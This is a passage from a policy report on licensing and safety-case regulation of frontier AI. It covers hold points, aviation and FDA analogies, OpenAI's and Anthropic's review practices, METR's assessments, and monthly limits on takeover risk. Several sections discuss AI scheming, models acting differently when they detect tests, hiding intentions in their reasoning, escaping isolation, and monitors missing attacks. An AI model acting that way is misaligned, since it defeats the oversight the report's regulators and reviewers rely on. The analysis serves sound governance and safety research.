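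A trigger based on a change in use avoids the measurement problem. The company files when it first gives employees access to the model, first uses it for AI research, or first offers it to the public. But use often changes gradually. Engineers may ask a model to check a few lines of training code, then to write some. A year later, it may be running experiments with little supervision. The company can describe nearly all of this as testing. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to look at what a model is doing and decide whether that counts as AI research. It would like exceptions for safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

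A calendar period is the simplest trigger to check. Under one of the AI Futures Project's options, companies could use a model for AI research only once nine months had passed since it finished training. Such a rule also limits how fast each model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a nine-month wait would allow only one new generation a year, a 90-day wait four, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's 14-day trial 26. The 14-day wait gives staff some time for tests, but it would hardly slow the cycle unless companies could already produce a new generation within weeks. The AI Futures Project also points out that under its rule the public would get a model before the company could use it for AI research, which reverses the usual order and gives outsiders time to find its faults.

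Calendar rules need a date on which training ended, but The Decoder has noted that companies increasingly update models without fully retraining them. If every small update resets that date, a model that a company keeps updating will never become old enough to use. If updates don't reset it, a company can finish a modest model early and add the important improvements later.

The five hold points need more than one type of trigger. Compute suits the start of training, when there is nothing else to measure. For internal deployment and release, a trigger based on a change in use is easier to enforce, and capability tests can then determine how demanding the safety case must be.

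### Licences modelled on aircraft

Aircraft regulators also have to choose when to examine a design. In the US, the FAA must approve the design of a new model of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. The maker and the agency first agree on a certification basis, a list of the requirements that the design must meet. The maker then plans and carries out a test or analysis for each requirement. If the agency is satisfied, it issues a type certificate, "type" being its term for the design, and the maker needs further approval for major changes. This approach is attractive for AI because one trained model, like one aircraft design, can exist in thousands of copies.

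*Certified Safe* borrows this procedure for the largest AI projects, but requires approval before training as well as before deployment. Aircraft makers can build a prototype before they have a type certificate, and it poses little danger while it stays in a hangar, but an AI model can be stolen from a data centre or act over a network before anyone has certified it. Between the two approvals, the regulator can estimate the model's abilities from intermediate versions and compare the estimates with the company's forecast.

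Between the two gates, the company holds a trained but uncertified model for a long time. *Certified Safe* treats internal use of such a model as a possible breach and lists unsanctioned deployment among its five main difficulties. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a full list of requirements for deployment or run tests reliable enough to show that a model meets them. The comparison with aviation is weakest here, because an aircraft engineer can consult decades of requirements on wings and engines, while an AI regulator would have to write most of its requirements from scratch.

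ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's proposal for Britain, sets out three kinds of licence. One is a training licence, which a developer would need for any model above 10^25 operations. To get it, the developer would have to present plans for managing risk, including how it would shut the system down. Another is an application licence, which would cover products that developers build on a licensed model. The regulator would automatically approve products that don't significantly upgrade capability, so that it could concentrate on those that do.

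Data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence and would have to know who their customers are. A data centre exactly at that limit, running at full speed, would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to complete a 10^25-operation training run. The licence would therefore cover sites much too small to train a frontier model quickly on their own, which would make it harder for a developer to hide a large run by spreading it over several sites.

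Automatic approval would save the regulator a lot of work, but somebody has to decide whether an upgrade is significant. If the developer decides, it can describe a major upgrade as minor, much as ONR warns that nuclear operators may put work in too low a category. ControlAI also wants to ban some activities outright, including AI systems that improve other AI systems. Under that ban, no safety case could get permission for automated research, so it would have no hold point. The ban would also forbid work that Anthropic says it already does.

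Amodei's outline for American legislation is less strict than ControlAI's but covers more stages. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and a waiting period before a model helps build its successors. A risk assessment makes a company wait for permission only if somebody can reject it, so the effect on training would depend on how Congress wrote that power.

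### OpenAI's own stages

OpenAI has gone furthest in describing hold points for its own work. In guidelines published on 28 September 2026, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors what it does.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. After the training team writes its argument, another person writes a dissent report on any gaps in it, with a separate view of the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the argument, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. The dissent report partly answers Leveson, because it gives someone the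 job of looking for danger.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The stage reviews OpenAI described in November also cover internal and external deployment, and the company relies more on the model's good behaviour as it gives the model wider access. Automated research has no stage of its own in this scheme.

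The company still writes the standard, runs the tests, chooses the reviewers and can change the rules. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has kept the option of adjusting its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model, which is when a cautious company would face the most pressure to relax them. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release after bad results, but outsiders cannot tell from it how many doubtful models were released. thezvi thinks the September guidelines, if fully implemented, might not be enough but would be far better than present practice. That seems right. A government could turn much of the procedure into law by giving the veto to someone outside the company.

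### What drug-style approval takes for granted

An outside veto may not be enough to make approval work. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that approval regulation works for medicines because the regulator can identify the product, measure its risks, and observe the firm developing and testing it. Frontier AI meets these conditions at some hold points but not at others.

A drug regulator approves a specific molecule, but what an AI regulator would approve is easier to define at some steps of development than at others. At public release, it is a particular version of a model with particular safeguards, although the company may update it the following week. A planned training run is also fairly easy to define by its budget, data and computing power. Reinforcement learning is harder to define because one base model can lead to several products, as OpenAI hopes the model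 behind GPT-6.1 Astra will. Internal deployment covers a changing combination of model, tools and access rights, and automated research is an activity with no single product.

Drug regulators usually know what harm to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, for which researchers have standard measurements and well-tested probability models. Trials also produce enough cases for ordinary statistics to work. AI developers can also count some failures, such as how often a model exceeds its instructions, and they have more of this evidence at release than before pretraining. But nobody can estimate the chance of a model escaping control this way, because that would require letting many escapes happen. Carpenter and Ezell describe such harms as deeply uncertain, meaning that nobody can assign them reliable probabilities. This problem affects all five hold points and is worst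 at the first, when there is no model to test.

Drug companies can't easily hide development, because trials need patients and hospitals, and insurers want to know what they are paying for. A large training run is also visible if the regulator licenses data centres, and anyone can see a public release. But internal deployment and automated research can be done with a company's existing computers and staff, so outsiders may never notice that they have begun. These are also the steps at which a company could benefit most from a powerful model without submitting a safety case.

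The law can create some of the missing conditions. The FDA's authority rests partly on legal categories, such as the "investigational new drug", that define exactly what a firm must register. Congress could similarly require companies to register each base model and report each new use. Only a few firms develop frontier AI, which Carpenter and Ezell consider helpful for approval regulation. Those firms will need permission again for their next models, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. However, registration won't make a catastrophic risk measurable, and a regulator will learn about unregistered internal use only if it has people inside the company or if employees are willing to report it.

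### Assessing a company over a period

The AI Futures Project deals with the missing product by assessing the company instead. Its proposal has four options, which it suggests a government could introduce roughly in order of difficulty, choosing only one of the second and third:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones.
2. A minimum share of each company's computing power for serving outside customers, perhaps 70%, and another for published safety research, perhaps 25%.
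3. A limit on the models that companies may use for AI research, such as the nine-month rule.
4. A maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate from safety cases.

The group thinks the fourth option is best if a government can carry it out well. Assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from everything a company plans to do over a coming period, and the government would set a monthly limit on that risk. The assessors would have to look ahead, because a single irreversible failure would leave no chance to correct the estimate. They would also have to look beyond any one model. The group expects companies to produce new algorithms and much more capable systems in quick succession once AI does most of the research, so a certificate for one model could be out of date before the assessors had finished the next.

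This approach covers matters that are hard to fit into a safety case for a single model. Assessors could ask what the company will do if its next training run produces a more capable model than expected, or if staff catch a model trying to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. They could also ask whether anyone has the authority to withdraw that model. A company that found a safer method could keep working, whereas a waiting period would delay it regardless.

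The AI Futures Project wrote the proposals in less than a week and calls them tentative. It lists serious weaknesses in the fourth option. Companies would press assessors to lower their estimates, and a government could use a vague judgement to punish a company it disliked. Assessors who look only a month or so ahead would give companies little reason to invest in safety research that takes years. Under a calendar rule, by contrast, anyone can check whether a company waited.

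A regulator can use different methods for different steps. Pretraining and public release have clear starting points, so the regulator can require permission for each. Internal deployment and automated research go on continuously, so a monthly or quarterly assessment would suit them better. Each assessment should state what the assessors assumed about the company's models, and the company should have to stop and file again if a model proves more capable than they assumed.

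## What the case must show and how the risk is judged

The company has to explain why any step that legally requires permission would not lead to a catastrophe. It can argue that the model is unable to cause one, that safeguards would stop the model from doing so, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to try. Most safety cases will combine these arguments, because a model that is too weak to cause one kind of harm may still be able to cause another.

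### Inability, safeguards and trust

In an inability argument, the company uses capability tests to show that the model fails at tasks it would have to master before it could do the harm, even with good prompts, the right tools and some extra training. This is the easiest argument to check, because it doesn't depend on the model's aims or on staff keeping the safeguards running. It no longer works once the model starts to pass the tests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated" by August 2026, meaning its models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further gains. A company can write harder tests, but it will need a different argument once its models pass those too.

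It can then argue from safeguards, such as limits on who may use the model, filters on dangerous requests, isolation from the internet, and monitoring by staff and other AI systems. The main evidence is a record of serious attempts to defeat them. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. The company also has to show that the safeguards are running as described. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, previously unnoticed, in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content). A safety case written during those months could have described the intended safeguard accurately and still been wrong. Arguments from safeguards hold for longer than inability arguments, but they also weaken as models get better at finding ways round the safeguards.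 OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

In a trust argument, the company claims that the model won't do the harm even when it has the chance. The evidence includes records of how the company trained the model, its behaviour in staged situations where it could gain by misbehaving, and logs from everyday use. So far this evidence is limited. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a big improvement, but a model that had 1,000 chances to scheme each day and took 1% of them would still scheme ten times a day. OpenAI says that while it is still researching a model, it cannot fully rely on the model's good behaviour to prevent harm. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president,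 Greg Brockman, think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

### A short argument tree

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common format, a top claim divides into smaller claims, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. About three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation by 2014. Here is a small tree for an imaginary company that wants 500 of its engineers to use a new coding model for three months.

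- Top claim: three months of use by these engineers will not lead to a catastrophe.
  - Reasoning: the company has listed the ways in which the model could cause one, and has dealt with each.
    - Claim A: the list of hazards is complete enough. Evidence: the company's hazard log and comments on it from outside experts.
    - Claim B: the model cannot help an employee make a biological weapon. Evidence: low scores on tests that biologists wrote.
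    - Claim C: the model cannot attack computers outside the company, because it has no internet access and a second AI monitors it. Evidence: the monitor caught all 100 staged attacks, and a team of testers failed to break out.
    - Claim D: the model will not plant flaws in the code it writes. Evidence: it had the opportunity in 2,000 staged tasks and never did so.

Claim B is an inability argument, claim C relies on safeguards, and claim D relies on trust.

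A reviewer would probably start with claim A, because a missing hazard undermines the whole tree. The list omits both the theft of the model's weights and the possibility that the model speeds up the company's research so much that a more dangerous successor arrives before anyone is ready for it. Evidence for the other claims, however good, doesn't address either hazard. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, points to hazards that are especially easy to miss, such as several models causing a disaster together, or one model contributing to it through a long chain of events. thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which depend on listing the risks. Reviewers can reduce the problem by writing their own list before they read the company's, so that its choices don't influence theirs.

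The tests behind claim B may be too weak. In November 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can hide how a model behaves in practice. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains that a model may answer safely at first, then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. If the biologists asked each question only once, a low score is weak evidence of what an employee could get from the model by trying for a week. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is another reason to ask what the testers left out.

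The perfect score behind claim C is also just about compatible with a miss rate of 3%, because a monitor that misses 3% of attacks has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of catching 100 in a row. The result applies only to attacks like the staged ones. To show with the same confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one attack in a million, the company would have to stage about three million attacks and the monitor would have to catch them all.

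A deeper problem with Claim D is that the model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. A reviewer should ask in how many of the 2,000 tasks the model's written reasoning mentioned a test. If it did so in 600, those results are close to worthless as evidence of trustworthiness. The other 1,400 are better evidence, though a model can notice a test without mentioning it. The Indian Express reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track this awareness and set levels of awareness that would block further progress. Developers should also keep the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders during training, according to the guidelines, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. The reviewer could also replay tasks from the engineers' ordinary work, which look less like tests, and check whether the model's behaviour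 changes.

Claims C and D support each other only if they don't fail for the same reason. The company may argue that the monitor would catch a model that turned out to be untrustworthy, but if the monitor is another copy of the same model, it may share the fault it is supposed to detect. The reviewer then can't multiply two small probabilities of failure to get a tiny one.

### What safety engineers would change

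Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, would instead object that all of this tree's evidence about the model comes from after its training. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they sketch a tree for two dangers, a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction and a model that deceives its developer about its aims. They support the claim that each danger is under control with evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. Under this approach, claim D would also need an account of what the company did in training to make sabotage less likely.

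They also find missing steps in existing AI work. In one framework for cyberattacks, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The company has to explain in that argument why its tests cover the attacks that matter, and without it the reviewer has to guess whether they do.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan also ask who decides which harms count. Clymer and colleagues, in their early paper on AI safety cases, set the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model with badly specified goals could do serious harm without reaching that threshold, and it isn't clear when those goals become a hazard that the case must address. A regulator would have to decide which harms count before anyone writes a case. Otherwise, a company could meet the objective by defining harm narrowly.

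The York researchers also object to a proposal to write a separate safety case for pretraining, because they think it splits up decisions that affect one another. A law with several hold points could easily cause the same problem, with a separate document for each. Nuclear builders avoid this by extending the same safety case as the project moves from one hold point to the next.

Their most general criticism is that the early AI papers recommend safety cases partly because other hazardous industries use them, and this reason no longer holds if AI companies borrow the name without the methods. They are right, but those industries have not measured how much their safety cases reduce accidents, so even copying the methods faithfully would not prove that an AI system was safe.

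The worked example does not settle the hardest question, which is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can't remove everything relevant to weapons from the training data, so they train the model on human feedback, which is imperfect, and then add further safety training. The company documents each step and decides whether to accept the risk that remains. An approval body would have to decide this too, and would need some idea of how large that risk is.

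### A limit of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project suggests 1% per company as an example of its monthly limit on the risk of irreversible AI takeover. It derives the figure from the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which it supposes would last 18 months at full speed. It supposes that going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of takeover, and that a regime based on safety cases could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Split among three frontier companies, the 40% risk averages roughly 1% a month each. The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it is to align.

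The arithmetic is easy to check. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^54, or about 58%, so the cumulative risk is

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%.

By the same method, a 75% risk at full speed is about 2.5% a month for each company, so the proposed limit would cut the monthly risk by more than half.

But the rule is supposed to slow the companies down, so the dangerous period may well last longer than 18 months. Over 30 months, the same monthly limit allows a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 0.57% a month. Because a monthly limit doesn't cap the total, a regulator that cares about the total should set a limit for the whole period and lower the monthly limit if the period gets longer.

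This calculation assumes a constant monthly risk, but the total depends almost entirely on the average. If each company ran a risk of 0.5% a month for nine months and 1.5% a month for the next nine, the total would still be about 42%. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer, so it would set the maximum for any single month above the 1% average.

The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, which is much more doubtful. The companies train their models in similar ways, so one mistake could make them all fail at once. If they always failed together or not at all, the total would fall to 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17%. But dependence can also raise the total. The theft of one company's model, for example, might lead the others to cut corners, which would push their risk above 1%.

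The AI Futures Project calls its limit of 1% a month enormously high in one sense, and compares it with aviation. The FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a catastrophic failure condition, a fault that could destroy the aircraft. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or some 14,000 times the aviation limit. The harm the group has in mind is also far worse, since humanity would permanently lose control of its future and possibly die out. Buhl and colleagues set a limit of one in ten million a year in their chatbot sketch. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, over a million times as much.

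These limits differ so widely mainly because they were set on different grounds. Aviation's limit reflects the safety that engineers can achieve and passengers expect. The 1% limit is the group's guess at what the United States could achieve alone while China continued to develop AI. It makes sense only if the alternative is close to a 75% chance of disaster. Someone who put the total full-speed risk at 5% would calculate a monthly risk of about 0.1% per company, and by that estimate the limit would never stop anybody. Someone who doubted that China would race ahead would want a much stricter limit.

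### Whether anyone can estimate such a risk

Nobody has a failure rate for AI takeover, and experience would correct a bad estimate very slowly. Suppose an assessor puts a company's risk at 1% a month when it is really 5%. The chance of going 18 months without a catastrophe would be about 83% at a monthly risk of 1% and 40% at 5%. Eighteen months without a catastrophe would therefore be unsurprising either way, and would count slightly in favour of the wrong estimate.

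To estimate the risk of takeover, assessors would also have to agree on what counts as one. The AI Futures Project considers defining it by a late sign, such as a billion deaths, or an early one, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's data centre. It prefers early signs because a government that waited for a late one might already have lost the power to intervene. But early signs are vaguer and may be harder to agree on. In 2024 Kasirzadeh criticised company safety frameworks for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification, and a legal threshold would need to be much better justified.

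Numbers still have some use. If assessors have to write down 1% or 5% instead of "low", they can see where they disagree and ask which assumption produced the difference. Estimates are also more trustworthy for comparing two plans from the same company, because the plans share many unknowns. A company can measure some parts of the argument, such as how often a monitor misses staged attacks, and it would be sensible to require figures for those parts. But a single figure for the chance of catastrophe is better treated as a summary of the assessors' opinion than as a measurement.

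OpenAI still regards matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings "emergent complexity". thezvi doubts that following all of OpenAI's September guidelines would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The alternative is to accept or refuse a case on qualitative criteria. Feakins, Habli and Morgan favour the British test of reducing risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". They point out that the usual method, multiplying probability by severity, would seem to give an infinite risk for any model with even a negligible chance of causing human extinction. They think the British test eases this difficulty, but it does so only partly, because almost any precaution, including not building the model, looks justified when the possible harm is extinction. The test requires a company to keep improving, but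 the approval body can't use it to decide when the result is good enough.

They also suggest borrowing safety integrity levels, which are used in cars and other engineered systems. Engineers assess a hazard, assign it a level, and work out how much the safeguards must reduce the risk. The capability levels in AI companies' own policies are similar, but they aren't based on a common industry standard. An approval body could start with simpler conditions. It might refuse any case in which a single failure could lead to a catastrophe, or in which nobody has clear authority to withdraw the model. Reviewers can check such conditions without estimating a probability. They would still have to judge whether the whole argument was strong enough, and Anthropic's risk reports show how difficult that can be.

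### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The practice began in the summer of 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and that this would also hold for future models within a stated scope. METR (2025) reviewed the report with access to an unredacted draft.

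The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, changed during review. METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version and then one it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve the report in places.

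METR was much harsher about a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the danger that AI could add by speeding up research substantially, well before it automated research completely. Anthropic planned changes, but METR reached the same verdict in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

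Yet METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. An approval body deciding before release would have had only that evidence. Under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the company, it should have sent the case back, even though the model later turned out to be no great danger in this respect. That is a drawback of the rule, but the company could have fixed the faults in the survey, and would have had good reason to do so before submitting if it expected a refusal.

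Anthropic's second general report, published in August, ran to 186 pages and covered the period up to 15 July. It raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and kept the rating for automated research at "low", though ai.rud.is detected noticeably less conviction. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review, but had not done so when thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed parts of the report that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not redact it, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the company's checks.

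METR had far more access for its study of automated research. Anthropic gave it internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

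Part of the dispute was over whether to describe the speed-up from AI as roughly double or less than double. Anthropic's public report called it significant but short of doubling the pace of research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

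METR estimated an overall speed-up of about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

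With a range that wide, no reviewer could have established whether the company was above or below two. A law can deal with this by specifying who has the burden of proof. If a company has to show that it is still below a threshold, a finding that it has plausibly crossed is enough to trigger the stricter requirements, and reviewers don't need to resolve a difference of 0.03.

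## Who reviews the case and who approves it

METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed one of its own warning thresholds, but METR could only examine the evidence and publish its view. Anthropic would decide what to do. A safety-case rule takes that decision away from the company, so the law has to give it to someone else.

The heads of the leading companies accept this in principle. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test frontier models before release. All three have proposed a body that could limit access to models it considers too dangerous, but they disagree about who should hold that power. Their proposals and others' fall into four designs.

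| Design | Who examines | Who decides | Who pays | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | The agency, or private testers that it authorises | The government | Taxpayers, unless Congress charges fees | The courts |
| Industry-funded standards body | The body's staff, with government laboratories | The body | Mostly the AI companies | The federal agency that oversees it |
| Licensed private assessors | A private organisation | That organisation, or a regulator that reads its report | Usually the company under review | The regulator that issues the licences |
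| Several assessors combined | Several outside groups, each making its own estimate | A formula and a legal limit | Still open | Whoever sets the weights and the limit |

### A federal agency on the aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported such laws in several states because nobody could yet tell what form the dangers would take, and a stricter law might have targeted the wrong ones. He thought this reason no longer applied, given the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models like aircraft and to block or reverse the release of any that fell short of high safety standards.

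Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party must test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government then uses the assessment to decide whether the company may deploy the model. The tester could be a government agency like the FAA, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic's draft bill, however, leaves the final decision to a federal judge.

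He wants to confine the blocking power to those four risks and to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he doesn't say how companies would be protected. American companies can usually challenge an agency's decision in court, where a judge asks whether the agency stayed within the law and gave adequate reasons. This restrains an agency that invents grounds for a refusal, but does much less to restrain one that consistently takes the harsher of two defensible readings of thin evidence. A court case may also last longer than the model would have stayed on the market.

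The short list of risks could also omit a serious danger. In a footnote about Anthropic's own safety policy, Amodei writes that a company that commits itself to a fixed list of requirements may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks were never on the list. A company can rewrite its policy in a week, faster than Congress can rewrite a statute. If a fifth danger appeared, an agency with power over only four would have to let the release go ahead or stretch one of its categories to fit. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the agency add a risk temporarily, with the addition lapsing unless Congress confirmed it.

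### A standards body that the industry pays for

A month later Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms and inspects them. The firms fund it, and those that deal with the public generally have to join. It gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Claims Journal describes the SEC as essentially outsourcing oversight of the firms to FINRA. The SEC can reject FINRA's rules and overturn its disciplinary decisions.

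The body Hassabis proposes would write the tests for frontier models and set the benchmark scores that bring a model under its rules. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to run the tests that involve national security. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire scarce experts and pay for large amounts of computing power. At first, companies would voluntarily hand over models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. This requirement would also cover foreign models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download.

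Making voluntary testing compulsory would turn a testing service into an approval body, and Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when to do this. If the companies had a say, they might never agree that the tests were good enough. TechCentral cites Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who points out that international standards for banking and against money laundering worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. Without penalties, he says, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

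The board's makeup would also matter. Hassabis writes that it would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and TechCentral reports that independent members would have the majority. If the companies held most of the seats, the board would be approving its own members' products. An independent majority is better, but it may not be very independent if the companies choose those members.

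Thirty days is probably enough to run a fixed set of tests, but short for a safety case. Anthropic supplied METR with internal data over about 11 weeks for a study of one type of risk. Hassabis asks for tests, and neither he nor Amodei mentions a structured argument. A body that later had to judge safety cases would need different staff, because someone good at writing hacking tests may not notice that a company has left a hazard out of its argument.

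Both men also place the main checkpoint at release. No outside body would then decide on training, internal deployment or automated research, although Amodei's later outline covers more stages. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body Hassabis proposes could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew.

In the same week as Hassabis's proposal, Claims Journal reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan inside the Trump administration. People familiar with it described an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set the safety standards, since banks worried about AI hacking and AI companies wanted more predictable treatment. It was unclear which tests the plan would require, who would pay for them,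 or what the SEC would do.

The SEC would be an odd supervisor for the new industry-funded body because its expertise is in securities. It could formally overrule the body, but an overseer that can't follow a technical argument will tend to defer to the organisation it oversees. The body would then make the final decisions in practice.

Both plans came shortly after a chaotic episode in June, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. According to TechCentral, he acted after researchers at Amazon got round one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was but had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said followed no rules or protocol.

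Under Hassabis's plan, the body would have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol before release, so the company would have known in advance what it had to pass. But the plan would leave export-control powers unchanged, and an administration that disliked an approval could still use them to stop the model, as it did in June. A law that creates an approval body should therefore also state when the government may overrule it.

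### Ball's objection to a single licensing body

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball argues against giving the decision to any single licensing body. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology". He argues that frontier AI is a general-purpose technology whose risks are so broad that one body could hardly understand them all. The body would also, he says, face political pressure from the AI industry and from groups that oppose AI.

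His complaint about breadth can be partly answered, because a licensing body doesn't have to judge everything that AI might do to society. Amodei's list of four risks is short enough that the body can hire specialists in each, as nuclear and offshore regulators do for the risks they oversee. But the list may miss something.

The complaint about power is harder to answer. A body that can block any frontier model can badly damage a company and keep a useful technology from everyone else. It would often have to decide on weak evidence, which makes a biased decision hard to tell from a cautious one. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about its own preferred design.

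Ball would start with national transparency rules and more government testing for threats to national security. He would then build a network of private organisations to inspect the companies and check their claims about safeguards. His examples of organisations that already do such work include METR and Apollo Research.

These inspections would be valuable. A private verifier might have found the gap in Anthropic's classifier well before eleven months had passed. But nobody approves anything under Ball's scheme, which mainly deals with companies that misdescribe their safeguards. A company that truthfully reported a 5% chance of catastrophe would pass because its claims would match the facts, even if the public would not accept that risk.

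### Private assessors with the power to approve

A government could go further than Ball and license several private organisations to approve safety cases. The AI Futures Project compares this to how governments approve college accreditors and ship classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships. This would make power less concentrated, and an assessor with a better method could win work from a slower rival.

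The usual reply is that private bodies would compete for clients by being lenient. A company that can choose its assessor has every reason to choose the one most likely to accept its case, and a strict assessor will lose business. This can happen even if every assessor is honest. Suppose that three of them would each accept a certain doubtful case with a probability of 30%, and that they judge independently. A company that may go from one to the next until somebody accepts has a chance of

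1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

A company that takes its safety case to several assessors until one accepts it can more than double its chance of approval, even if no assessor lowers its standards. Over the following years, the assessors that refused would notice that they were losing clients to the one that accepted.

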